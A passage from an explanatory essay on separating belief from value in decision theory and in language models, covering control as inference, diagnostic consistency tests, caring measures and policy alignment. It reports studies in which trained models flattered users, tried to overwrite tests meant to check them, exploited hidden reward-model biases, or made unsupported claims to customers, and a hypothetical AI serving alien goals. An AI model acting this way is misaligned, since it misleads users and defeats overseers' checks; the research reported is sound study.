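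Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can consider theories about malicious agents without being one. If such a theory became the most probable one, the system's explanations should reveal it, and its estimates of harm would rise, so it would block more actions. This is a good answer for theories that correctly describe a malicious agent and the damage it does. It is less convincing for Christiano's case, because a theory whose predictions the agents control would assign a low probability to the harms they want to hide. However, the design requires future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, which should make such theories longer and so less likely. Bengio and colleagues set aside the possibility of someone deliberately engineering the prior or the data.

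### Goals written as expectations

Other designs represent goals as probabilities. *Active inference*, a theory that began in neuroscience, describes an agent as acting to make its observations match the ones it expects. For example, a hiker "expects" a body temperature of 37°C. If she measures 35°C, she puts on a coat to warm up, so the expectation works as a goal. Any utility function over a finite list of outcomes can be written this way, by giving each outcome a probability proportional to e^U, where U is its utility. An outcome whose utility is 2 higher than another's is then about 7.4 times as "expected".

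Active inference expresses preferences as probabilities, but the standard version keeps them separate from the probabilities it uses for prediction. One set describes what the agent will probably observe if it takes a given action, and the other describes what it would prefer to observe. The hiker needs both, because if she relied only on the second she would conclude that she was warm. The merger of belief and value is therefore mostly a matter of notation, and researchers who use the theory still have to say which set they mean. *Normative active inference* (2025) applies the theory to law and distinguishes three ways a law might influence someone. A speed limit could make a driver dislike speeding, make her expect a fine, or put her in a context where a different ranking of outcomes applies.

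*Control as inference* goes further by treating a decision as an ordinary problem of Bayesian updating. The designer adds an imaginary event called "success", whose probability is proportional to e^payoff. The agent then assumes that it succeeded and works out which action it most likely took. If the result of every action is certain, this method ranks the actions correctly, because an action's score, ln(e^payoff), equals its payoff.

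It goes wrong when results depend on chance. Suppose a gamble pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while a sure option pays 2. The gamble is worth only 0.5 on average, but the scores are

Gamble: ln(0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰) = ln(15.74) ≈ 2.76

Sure option: ln(e²) = 2

So the agent gambles. Its probability of winning if it gambles also changes, from 10% to

0.1 × e⁵ / (0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 94%

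This is correct as hindsight, because most gamblers who succeed by our definition will have won. The agent's mistake is to use it as a forecast. Mayraz's formula for wishful thinking gives the agent's new probability when k is 1.

We can see where the extra value comes from by imagining that the agent chooses its own probability of winning, q, and pays a penalty for departing from the evidence:

5q − [q × ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/0.9)]

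The best q is about 0.943. The agent then expects a payoff of 4.714 and incurs a penalty of 1.958, for the same score of 2.756. In effect, conditioning on success lets the agent choose how chance events turn out as well as which action it takes.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial by Levine (2018), explains the repair. The agent may adjust only the probabilities of its own actions, while the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay fixed. With q fixed at 0.1, the penalty is zero and the gamble scores 0.5.

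| | Score of gamble | Score of sure option | Belief in winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on success | 2.76 | 2 | 94% |
| Chances held fixed | 0.5 | 2 | 10% |

The flaw can also be hard to notice, because it depends on the units. If we divide all the payoffs by ten, the unrepaired agent scores the gamble at 0.06 and the sure option at 0.2, and chooses correctly. Changing the units would not affect the choice of an agent that maximizes expected utility. The repair restores the distinction that the method had blurred by requiring the designer to mark which probabilities describe the agent's choices and which describe the world.

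### Do language models act on the beliefs they state?

A language model has no part labelled "beliefs". We can ask it for a probability, but its answer might be unrelated to how it makes decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such a mismatch that does not require knowing what the model values.

Suppose a model assigns each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses heart disease in 40 of these patients. If the 30% reflects all the model's information about them, the disease should be equally common among the patients it diagnosed and those it did not. If 18 of the 40 have it (45%) but only 12 of the other 60 do (20%), the model's diagnoses contain information that its stated probability left out. No set of values could explain this difference, because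 the model would have to give more weight to the patients who are actually ill without any information about who they are.

The test allows the worth of an action to depend on the true state, so it avoids the assumption that caused trouble with Mr Smith's bets. But it assumes that this worth does not depend on the evidence itself. Without that restriction, we could explain any diagnosis by supposing that the model likes making it for patients with those symptoms.

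Yamin and colleagues used four diagnostic tasks. Two used real patient data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's models of fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. To see how much this mattered, they measured how much better they could predict the patient's true condition from the model's action and stated probability together than from the stated probability alone.

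| Model | Average reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

The gaps were small for the stronger models, and for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning the average gap could be zero. They varied by task, from 2% for fever to 16% for heart disease. A gap can arise without the model hiding anything. If it rounds both 27% and 33% to 30% in its answers, for instance, its decisions may still reflect the difference.

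A second test checked whether models consistently move towards the same kinds of action when their stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and Llama failed on fever. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a nearly rational agent who really holds the stated beliefs. They point out that the model could still be misreporting its beliefs.

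Misreporting in these tasks could be quite simple. Suppose a model treats patients whenever it thinks the chance of disease is above 20%, which makes sense if missing a case is 4 times as bad as a false alarm. If it halves every probability before stating it, it will seem to treat patients above 10%, as if missing a case were 9 times as bad. It would pass both tests, because halving keeps the patients in the same order and loses no information. The tests can therefore show that a stated probability leaves out information, but they cannot confirm its size. An assistant that adopted the model's apparent values but used accurate probabilities would treat too many patients.

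### Measuring what a model prefers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then used the choices to fit a utility to each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently, and their preferences between lotteries came closer to matching expected utility. The same pattern appeared when the odds were not stated. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average of its utilities for particular Democrats winning, weighted by their chances.

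That is Jeffrey's averaging rule, so the finding suggests that something like belief and something like value combine in these models' answers as the theory requires. The rule alone does not identify either one, since Eve's preferences also obeyed it and fitted many belief-value pairs. Lotteries with stated odds could help. Suppose they show that a model values a win by one candidate at 10 and a win by another at 0, and it values the news that one of the two has won at 7. It then acts as if the first is 70% likely to be the winner. This inference assumes that the model takes the stated odds at face value and that its choices between sentences reflect preferences it also acts on elsewhere.

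*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) casts doubt on the second requirement. The study compared 15 tests of preference, ten established and five new, with three games in which a model played a scripted partner for up to five rounds. In the first game, players chose how much to contribute to a common good. In the second, they had to contribute enough between them to avoid the risk of a shared loss. In the third, they drew on a resource that could run out. The models were Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8.

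Abels and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to money, equality and the environment, and how it divided the weight on money between itself and its partner. At the same time, they estimated how the model departed from perfect decision-making, for example by looking only one round ahead, repeating its last move or choosing at random. A model might contribute little because it gives little weight to its partner's money or because it plans badly, and estimating the weights and the departures together stops the method from automatically treating bad planning as selfishness.

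All three models gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's money in the preference tests, but almost none to their partner's in the games. The difference remained in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. Predictions based on the preference tests would have greatly overestimated how generously the models played.

The researchers also gave the models instructions about what to value, in 23 combinations with a definite target. The fitted weights followed the instructions fairly well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games. But a model told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.98 in the shared-loss game and 0.42 in the resource game. Settings fitted in one game generally predicted choices in another at least as accurately as did the assumption that the model followed its instructions perfectly. This suggests the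 fitted settings describe something fairly stable about how the model plays.

The study did not measure beliefs. The researchers told each model what rule its partner followed and assumed that the model expected the partner to follow it. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.4 to her and 0.8 to her partner, who copies her previous move. She then loses 0.6 on each token now and gains 0.8 in the next round, so even a selfish player should contribute. If she doubts that he will copy her, she will contribute only if she cares about him. A model that misunderstood the rule could therefore look more or less generous than it is. Abels and colleagues acknowledge this problem for games with unknown partners, and do not claim that their method finds the only possible way to separate preferences from decision-making. The method also starts by assuming that good planning is more likely than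 bad, the sort of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann argued we cannot avoid.

### Training a goal or a fact

Retraining offers a more direct test. If belief and value are separate inside a model, retraining should be able to change its goals without changing its beliefs. New facts should change what it does, but only in ways that serve its existing goals.

*Machine Bullshit* (Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of changing a model's goals. It compares what a shopping assistant told customers about a product with the probabilities the same model gave in a multiple-choice question. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had a desirable feature, it claimed that the product did about a fifth of the time before RLHF and more than four fifths of the time after. Its multiple-choice answers changed far less. So training on customers' approval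 seems to have changed what the model said more than what it believed. But the multiple-choice answers are also things the model says, and we need a reason to trust them more than what it told customers. The tests by Yamin and colleagues could provide one by showing which of the two better accounts for the model's decisions.

Other researchers have changed the factual claims that models are trained on. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude exploits flaws in its training tasks, without demonstrating the behaviour. Models trained on documents claiming that Claude does exploit such flaws became more likely to flatter users, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests meant to check their work. Further standard training removed the most serious behaviour.

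Purely descriptive text had therefore changed the models' behavior, but it is hard to say whether it changed a belief or a value. The models may have learned that cheating works, and cheated in pursuit of a goal they already had. Or they may have learned that models like them cheat, and acted to match the description. In the second case, a factual statement about the models would have given them a new goal, which would be a problem for any plan to teach an AI facts and values separately.

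In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, and it began to exploit the other five as well. It had learned about those five only from the documents, so it was using facts from one kind of training to carry out a habit from another. We would expect this if belief and value are at least partly separate. The result does not show that they are stored in different places, or that engineers could remove the habit without affecting the facts.

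To find out where a model stores its beliefs, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Yamin and colleagues point out that the researchers have to label the statements first. The probe therefore learns to find whatever in the model best matches those labels, which may not be what determines the model's actions.

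## Thought experiments: probability as a measure of caring

The experiments on people and the tests of language models rest on the assumption that thinking a possibility is likely differs from caring about what happens in it. Some philosophers and decision theorists question this when the possibilities are whole worlds. If an agent gives one world a weight of 90% and another a weight of 10%, these numbers may measure how much it cares about each world, not how likely each is to be real. Such weights are called a *caring measure*. The idea comes partly from quantum physics and partly from decision theory.

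### Olives on one branch, chocolate on the other

In quantum theory, physicists use the Born rule to calculate the probability of each measurement result by squaring the size of a number called the result's amplitude. For example, a particle's spin might have a 30% chance of being measured as "up" and a 70% chance of being measured as "down". In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett published in 1957, both results happen. The world splits into branches, each with a copy of the observer, and the 30% and 70% become the weights of the branches.

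But if both results are certain, it is unclear what is 70% likely. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that nothing has to be 70% likely. On this view, an observer who expects to split should care about her successors in proportion to the weights of their branches, and this gives us what we need from probability.

Greaves imagines having to decide, before a measurement, whether to sign a form. If she signs, her successor on the spin-up branch will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her successor on the spin-down branch will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1 to her, olives −1 and nothing 0. With the weights above, signing is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so she should sign.

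This is an ordinary expected utility calculation, but on Greaves's account the person about to split is not uncertain about anything. She knows that one successor will eat olives and the other chocolate, and she only has to weigh their interests against each other. Greaves relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that to care about our future is to care about whoever will continue our mental life in the right way. After a split there are two such people, so she should care about both. Greaves thinks that whether weights that guide choices like this should be called "probability" is a verbal question.

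Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects that a branching world gives people something new to have preferences about. In a single world, someone who accepts an even chance of comfort or poverty will live only one of those lives. If the world branches, she will have a comfortable successor and a poor one, and she may dislike the inequality between them. A weighted sum of her successors' utilities ignores this inequality. Broome has the same worry about Harsanyi's weighted sum of different people's utilities.

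### Why these weights?

The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace have tried to prove that a rational person must care about her successors in proportion to their Born rule weights, even though it might seem fairer to care about them all equally, since all of them are real. One of their premises is that it should not matter to her how someone carries out a measurement, as long as it measures the same thing.

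Greaves doubts this premise. Suppose spin-up has a weight of 1/3 and spin-down 2/3. One device measures the spin directly and produces one branch for each result. Another uses an extra particle to produce three branches of equal weight, one counted as "up" and two as "down". Someone who cares equally about every successor gives spin-up half of her concern with the first device and a third with the second. So she has a reason to care which device the experimenter uses, and the premise simply assumes that she is wrong.

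Greaves rejects equal caring for a different reason: there is no definite number of branches. Splitting is gradual, and physicists can draw the branches more or less finely. This choice greatly affects the count but hardly affects the total weight of the branches with a given result. *Conquering Mount Everett*, by Khawaja, defends a form of branch counting against the charge that the number is too vague. Greaves concludes that we may have to accept caring by weight as a basic principle, much as we accept that people should care about their own futures.

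Physics supplies the numbers for this kind of caring, so it is not a matter of taste. It also does not replace belief. Greaves's later paper *On the Everettian epistemic problem* considers someone who is unsure whether the world branches at all. If she is 50% confident that it does, and spin-down would then have a weight of 0.7, the spin-down branch counts for 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 in her decisions. The 0.5 is her degree of belief that the world branches, and the 0.7 is how much she cares about the spin-down branch if it does.

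People can accept the many-worlds interpretation without accepting the caring measure. *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016) argues that branch weights are chances, and that people in a branching world can sensibly talk about being uncertain. Greaves originally rejected such talk. The later paper accepts it but maintains that the many-worlds interpretation does not need it.

### Four readings of a prior

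Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, reaches a similar idea without quantum physics in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* Dai treats probabilities as weights on complete possible histories of the world and asks what the weights could mean.

| Which worlds are real | What the weights measure | Dai's worry |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Belief about which world is real | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real |
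| All of them | Belief about which world I am in | Before I observe anything, I have no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| All of them, to different degrees | How real each world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All of them | How much I care about each world | It seems arbitrary which worlds I care about, but perhaps values are allowed to be arbitrary |

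The weights cannot be equal in the second case because there are infinitely many possible worlds, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1. Any usable prior must therefore favour some worlds, although it is supposed to represent complete ignorance. Which worlds the Solomonoff prior favours, for instance, depends on the choice of programming language. Evolution may have given people a sensible prior by a process rather like learning from evidence, but Dai replies that this process would also have needed a starting prior.

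Dai leans towards the last reading because it is "the most tolerant of arbitrariness". This is a fairly weak reason to accept it. The reading assumes that every possible world is real, which is much harder to believe than that we must start from a prior we cannot fully justify. Dai also concedes that the reading may only move a hard problem into the study of values, where people may never solve it.

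On this reading, an agent can care about a world without liking it. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who has defended the view, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Garrabrant cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads. This means preferring a dollar if the coin lands heads to a dollar if it lands tails, not wanting the coin to land heads.

### How a caring agent seems to learn

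An agent of this kind never has to conclude that a world is unreal, yet it can act as if it learns from experience. Suppose it gives worlds A and B a weight of 0.5 each, and a bell rings only in A. Before anything happens, it chooses a policy, which includes what to do if it hears the bell. The policy's score is

0.5 × (what happens in A) + 0.5 × (what happens in B)

After the caring agent hears the bell, its action affects only A, so it should do whatever is best in A. An agent that had updated its beliefs and become certain that it was in A would do the same. The caring agent still gives B a weight of 0.5, but that weight doesn't affect this decision.

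The same is true when the evidence is less decisive. Suppose the agent has many copies in each world, and the bell rings for 90% of them in A and 10% in B. Its actions after hearing the bell have a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 in B. The ratio is 9 to 1, so it acts like an agent that has used Bayes' rule to raise its probability for A to 90%. Critch's formula for the robot that divides a cake works the same way, with Alice and Bob in place of the two worlds.

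An *updateless agent* chooses its policy using its original weights and follows that policy whatever it observes. Dai, who proposed a decision theory for such agents, regards ordinary updating as an approximation that works in most situations. Updating works whenever an agent's choices after an observation affect only the worlds in which it makes that observation.

### Counterfactual mugging

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described a case in which the approximation fails. A predictor that is almost never wrong tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, it asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the money.

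| Policy | Heads (weight 0.5) | Tails (weight 0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates on tails gives heads a probability of 0. Paying would cost it $100 and bring it nothing, so it refuses. An updateless agent pays. Its original weight on heads matters this time, because what it does on tails determines what the predictor does on heads. Paying is the better policy if that weight is above about 1%, but at 0.5% paying would score 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100 = −$49.50.

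Treating probability as a measure of caring makes it easier to see why anyone would pay. If both worlds are real and the agent cares about them equally, it gives up $100 in the tails world so that a copy of itself receives $10,000 in the heads world. If only the tails world is real, the agent loses $100 and nobody gains.

However, an agent can pay without having a caring measure. Someone who thinks only one world is real might pay because she believes in keeping to the plan she would have chosen before the toss. An agent can also have a caring measure and refuse. Suppose a quantum measurement decides the toss, so that both results happen. On Greaves's account, an agent's caring measure covers only the branches in her own future, and parallel branches are irrelevant to her decisions. Once she is on the tails branch, none of her successors will receive the $10,000, so she has no reason to pay.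 Counterfactual mugging therefore tests whether an agent still cares about worlds it knows it is not in, not whether its probabilities measure caring.

Another variation replaces the coin with a question about mathematics, such as whether the 10,000th digit of pi is even. The digit is the same in every possible world, so nobody in another world can benefit from the payment. Garrabrant provisionally keeps ordinary probabilities for such questions, so even on this view, some of an agent's probabilities measure belief.

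### Wishful thinking and differences of taste

A commenter under Dai's post objected that if no fact makes one world the real one, it might seem sensible to care only about worlds where everything turns out well. The commenter added that science's preference for simple explanations leads to a world where terrible things can happen. Dai replied that people do not choose their weights for comfort, just as they do not try to improve their lives by giving everything infinite utility. Dai also asked whether the commenter, once convinced that all possible worlds were real, would put all their money into lottery tickets.

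Suppose a woman gives a weight of one in ten million to winning $1 million with a $1 ticket. The ticket is worth 10 cents to her. If she changed her weights so that winning had a weight of one half, she would spend her savings on tickets. But she has to use her present weights to decide whether to make the change, and by those weights she would lose an average of 90 cents on each ticket. The new weights would also make her stop caring about her copies who lose, so she would leave them without savings or insurance, and losing would be no more pleasant for them.

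This is a good reason not to adopt wishful weights, but it does not apply to someone who has always had them. The same commenter objected that the difference between a creationist and an atheist would then be a matter of taste. Dai accepted that rationality does not determine the original weights, and left that question to moral philosophy. But Dai added that thinking something does not make it so, because what people should believe after seeing evidence still follows from the weights they started with.

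Garrabrant develops this reply by distinguishing two kinds of belief. A *terminal* belief is part of a person's original weights, such as a preference for simple worlds. An *instrumental* belief is one she thinks follows from her terminal beliefs, and she can be wrong about that. Suppose someone gives Garrabrant's coin a 50% chance of heads because most coins are fair. She has overlooked that somebody picked this coin for a thought experiment, so her own preference for simple explanations does not support the 50% figure. Her belief is mistaken even if all her terminal beliefs are only preferences.

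That covers most everyday disagreements. The doctor who prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient is wrong by her own standards, because she would change her mind if she saw the patient's records. It does not cover disagreements between people whose original weights are so different that no evidence could bring them together. If probabilities are beliefs, two such people cannot both be right about which world is real, even if neither can persuade the other, but if probabilities measure caring, neither is mistaken. Dai and Garrabrant accept this consequence, which will count heavily against the view for anyone who thinks there is one real world.

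### Can caring explain why evidence counts?

Physicists believe quantum theory largely because the frequencies they observe match its probabilities. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible sequence of results occurs on some branch, so it is unclear why seeing one particular sequence should make anyone more confident in the theory.

Suppose Alice is 50% confident in many-worlds quantum theory, which gives spin-up a branch weight of 0.9, and 50% confident in a single-world theory, which gives spin-up a chance of 0.5. When she updates on a result, she could assign it a probability of 1 under many-worlds, because that theory says every result happens somewhere. Or she could treat the branch weights as if they were chances.

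| How Alice updates | Confidence in many worlds after spin-up | After spin-down |
|---|---|---|
| Every result counts as certain | 67% | 67% |
| Branch weights count like chances | 64% | 17% |

Under the first rule, Alice becomes more confident in many worlds whatever she sees. Greaves regards this as absurd, though *Probability in the Everett World* argues that the rule is more defensible than Greaves allows.

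Greaves defends the second rule by treating it as a plan that Alice makes before the measurement. She has to decide how confident she will be after each result, and the plan cannot depend on which theory is true, because she doesn't know. One argument for the rule is that if Alice's caring measure determines which bets she accepts, then under any other plan a bookmaker could offer her bets that each seem fair to her but together lose money on every branch.

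Another argument is about accuracy. Suppose Alice wants her confidence in many worlds, x, to be close to 1 if the theory is true and close to 0 if it is false, and measures her error by the square of the distance. For the case in which she sees spin-up, she should choose x to make

0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − x)² + 0.5 × 0.5 × x²

as small as possible. The best x is 0.45/0.70, or about 64%, as in the second row of the table. The branch weight of 0.9 enters the sum just as a chance would, because Alice cares more about being accurate on branches with more weight.

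In *Everett and evidence*, Greaves and Myrvold (2008) build a general account of this kind without assuming that any branching theory is true. They conclude that statistical evidence can support many-worlds theory just as it supports an ordinary theory with chances. March explains in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?* that someone who follows their method becomes increasingly confident that the true weights, or chances, are close to the frequencies she has observed.

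On some branches, though, people see results that do not fit the Born rule. Dawid and Thébault argue that the theorem of Deutsch and Wallace then conflicts with the evidence, because it implies that these people should keep using the rule. March replies that the theorem applies only on the assumption that many-worlds theory is true. A person who sees such results can lose confidence in the theory while accepting that, if it were true, the Born weights would be right.

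*The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) objects that Greaves's rule would make people increasingly certain that their brains keep branching, just because time passes. This doesn't seem to follow from the rule as Greaves states it. If Alice gives many-worlds theory 50% before the split, the two branches get 45% and 5%, which still total 50%.

A more serious worry, which Greaves credits to the philosopher Tim Maudlin, is that what Alice cared about yesterday seems irrelevant to what she should believe today. Greaves replies that after the measurement but before she looks at the result, Alice is uncertain which branch she is on. She can use the branch weights as her probabilities, and the arguments about planning show that her earlier caring and her later beliefs are consistent. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on Alice's beliefs about which branch she is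 on to explain why evidence counts, so it would not help someone who hoped to replace all such beliefs with caring.

*One world versus many* (Kent, 2009) uses imaginary worlds to separate caring from explanation. In one example, advanced beings simulate a world whose inhabitants have a machine with a button. Each time an inhabitant presses it, the beings replace the world with two successors, one where the machine prints 0 and one where it prints 1. They also make all experiences three times as intense in the 0 successor. This gives some reason to care three times as much about the people in that successor, which gives branch weights of 3/4 and 1/4.

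After 100 presses, about 90% of the total weight is on branches with at least 70 zeros. But only about one branch in 25,000 has that many, and most inhabitants see roughly 50. If they use Greaves and Myrvold's method to infer the weights from what they see, almost all of them will get the wrong answer. If the beings instead made three identical copies of the world with a 0 and one of the world with a 1, most inhabitants would see about 75 zeros, so the weights would help to explain what they see.

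Kent also describes a world in which the branches have no weights. Its inhabitants still infer weights that match their own results and conclude that branches like theirs are the important ones. Someone who sees 80 zeros and someone who sees 30 will each consider their own theory confirmed.

Greaves and Myrvold show that a person who accepts the Born weights as a guide to action can consistently learn from evidence. Kent's examples show that this does not explain why she sees what she does. Dai's reading has the same problem, because caring more about orderly worlds does not explain why we are in one. Its defenders can reply that we also have copies in disorderly worlds and only need to decide what to do, but then they give up on explaining why we see an orderly world.

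### People in complicated worlds

Benja Fallenstein titled a 2014 post on this subject "I like simplicity, but not THAT much", and the preference for simple worlds has an uncomfortable moral implication. If each extra bit of description halves a world's weight, a world whose description is 20 bits longer than ours has about a millionth of our world's weight. If the weights measure belief, the people in that world are very unlikely to exist. If the weights measure how much we care, those people are as real as we are, but one person's toothache here matters more than the same pain in a million people there. It is hard to see why someone's pain should matter less because the laws of physics in her world take longer to write down.

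Caring about all worlds more equally, the natural solution, would stop the agent from learning. Suppose the sun has risen every day so far. In one simple world it will keep rising, and in 1,000 complicated worlds, each with a description 20 bits longer, it will fail to rise tomorrow. With the usual weights, the complicated worlds together get about 0.1% of the total weight, and the agent plans for a sunrise. With equal weights they get 99.9%, and the agent should bet almost everything against a sunrise. If we keep the usual weights but multiply the utilities of people in complicated worlds by a million, we get almost the same bad bets, because only the product of weight and utility affects the decision.

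So the weights that lead to sensible predictions are hard to defend as moral weights, and replacing them with fairer ones leads to terrible predictions. A defender can reply, as Dai suggests in answer to the question about lottery tickets, that if people would go on behaving normally after learning that all possible worlds were real, they must already care more about simple worlds. But we would expect the same behaviour from people who think that complicated worlds are unlikely.

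### What the non-uniqueness theorems add

The rescaling behind the theorems about bets lets us describe any agent that maximises expected utility in terms of how much it cares about each world. If an agent gives worlds A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, we can call the worlds equally likely and multiply its utilities in A by nine. Kent similarly notes that we can always redescribe a more important branch as one with larger utilities.

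But the theorems also let us redescribe caring as probability. If a woman gives nothing to strangers abroad, we can say that she cares about them a great deal but doubts that they exist. Her choices fit this description, but nobody would take that as evidence that she has such doubts. Likewise, describing someone's probabilities as caring can fit all their choices without being true.

A ranking of news leaves less freedom in assigning probabilities. If an agent would be equally glad to learn that it was in A or in B, the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation cannot change the 9-to-1 ratio between their probabilities. Someone who prefers the caring reading can still take that ratio to measure concern, because this reading can reinterpret the numbers without replacing them as the transformation does. The caring reading would therefore be possible even if preferences fixed a single probability function.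 The fact that preferences often fit several gives it no special support.

We need something other than preferences to choose between the readings. It matters whether more than one world is real, since it is odd at best to describe a plan as caring about a world that does not exist. It also matters what people mean by their probabilities, particularly if a designer wants an AI to replace those probabilities with better ones. Most people who call a coin 90% likely to land heads think they are predicting what it will do. A defender of the caring reading has to argue, without relying on theorems about preferences, that these people are wrong or that they should mean something else.

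## Arguments about the target: whose beliefs should an AI act on

A designer may not know whether a woman's probabilities are predictions or partly measure what she cares about, but still has to decide which probabilities an AI will use when it acts for her.

### Two targets

Writing H for the human, an AI that uses value learning picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P_AI(world | the AI does a) × U_H(world)

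*Policy Alignment* recommends a different target. Let e stand for everything the AI has observed. The AI considers how welcome the proposition "the AI does a after seeing e" would be to the person, and picks the a with the highest value of

V_H(the AI does a after seeing e) = Σ P_H(world | the AI does a after seeing e) × U_H(world)

The AI now acts on both the person's probabilities and her utilities. Demski argues that, irrationality aside, a person wants a helper to do what she prefers it to do.

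This does not make the AI as ignorant as the person, because the proposition includes what the AI has seen. The doctor who did not know about her patient's allergy wanted him to have penicillin. But she would much rather hear "the AI withheld penicillin after reading that he is allergic" than "the AI gave him penicillin after reading that he is allergic". An AI with either target would therefore withhold it. The targets lead to different actions when the AI and the person would draw different conclusions from the same evidence, or when the AI starts out with knowledge that the person lacks.

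Policy alignment also avoids the trouble with the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation, which changes a person's probabilities and utilities but not her ranking of propositions. "The AI does a after seeing e" is one of those propositions, so the transformation doesn't change which action ranks highest. The AI has to learn her ranking, but not which probabilities and utilities lie behind it.

Suppose an AI will book either a garden or a hall for a woman's party. She thinks dry and wet weather are equally likely, and has no idea which venue the AI will choose. The table shows her own numbers, then a second pair that fits the same ranking.

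| | Her P | Her V | Second P | Second V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden, dry | 0.25 | 10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Garden, wet | 0.25 | −6 | 0.10 | −15 |
| Hall, dry | 0.25 | −2 | 0.20 | −2.5 |
| Hall, wet | 0.25 | −2 | 0.20 | −2.5 |
| Garden overall | 0.50 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Hall overall | 0.50 | −2 | 0.40 | −2.5 |

She prefers the garden on both accounts, so a policy-aligned AI books the garden. A value learner that forecasts a 50% chance of a dry day, whichever venue it books, might book the hall instead. With her own utilities, it scores the garden at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 and the hall at −2, so it books the garden. With the second set, it scores the garden at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−15) = −5 and the hall at −2.5, so it books the hall. This is the opposite of what she wants, even though its forecast is the same as hers, because the second set of utilities only makes sense for someone who thinks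 a garden party has an 83% chance of staying dry.

### Where the two targets disagree

Demski's examples assume the value learner knows the person's utilities perfectly, so any fault must lie in the probabilities. One is a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks for $100, and if it is even, it rewards players who would have paid. The AI has the first million digits of pi in memory and knows that this one is odd. The person knows at most a hundred digits and thinks odd and even are equally likely.

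A policy of paying is worth $4,950 by her probabilities, as it was with the coin, but −$100 by the AI's. A value learner refuses to pay, although she would want it to. If the predictor approaches her instead, the AI may try to stop her from playing.

Rohin Shah, commenting under *Policy Alignment*, thought the AI would be right to stop her, since it knows she will lose money. Demski replied with another game, meant for people who would not pay in the first. A predictor puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts the AI will take only half the contents, and $10 if it predicts the AI will take everything. The AI starts with a proof of what the predictor will do, so it treats the amount in the box as fixed, takes everything and gets $10. The person does not know the proof and expects $500 from a policy of taking half, so a policy-aligned AI can take half and get $500.

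Shah answered that the flaw is in how the AI makes decisions, not in its target, because a value learner with a good decision theory would also get $500 if the proof were not part of its prior. Demski agreed that removing the proof would help, but thinks it is hard to say how much else to remove. The AI must know enough to work out what its choices lead to, but not so much that it treats its own choice as already settled. Demski proposes the human prior as the natural compromise, but it is not obvious why a human's level of knowledge should be the right one, and using that prior would not help a person who happened to know the digit or the proof.

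The next example gives the AI a very broad prior, such as the Solomonoff prior, with no information specific to our world. The AI is updateless, so it keeps its original weights even after seeing that it is on Earth. Suppose a strange world has a weight of 1% and ours one in a million. Powerful beings in the strange world offer to give humans everything they could want there if the AI serves alien goals here. If total success for human values is worth 1 and total failure 0, accepting scores 0.01 and refusing 0.000001. The value learner accepts, and people on Earth lose everything. A policy-aligned AI refuses unless people themselves would approve. Demski does not think this bargain is likely, but finds it plausible that some odd world would outweigh ours and offer something similar.

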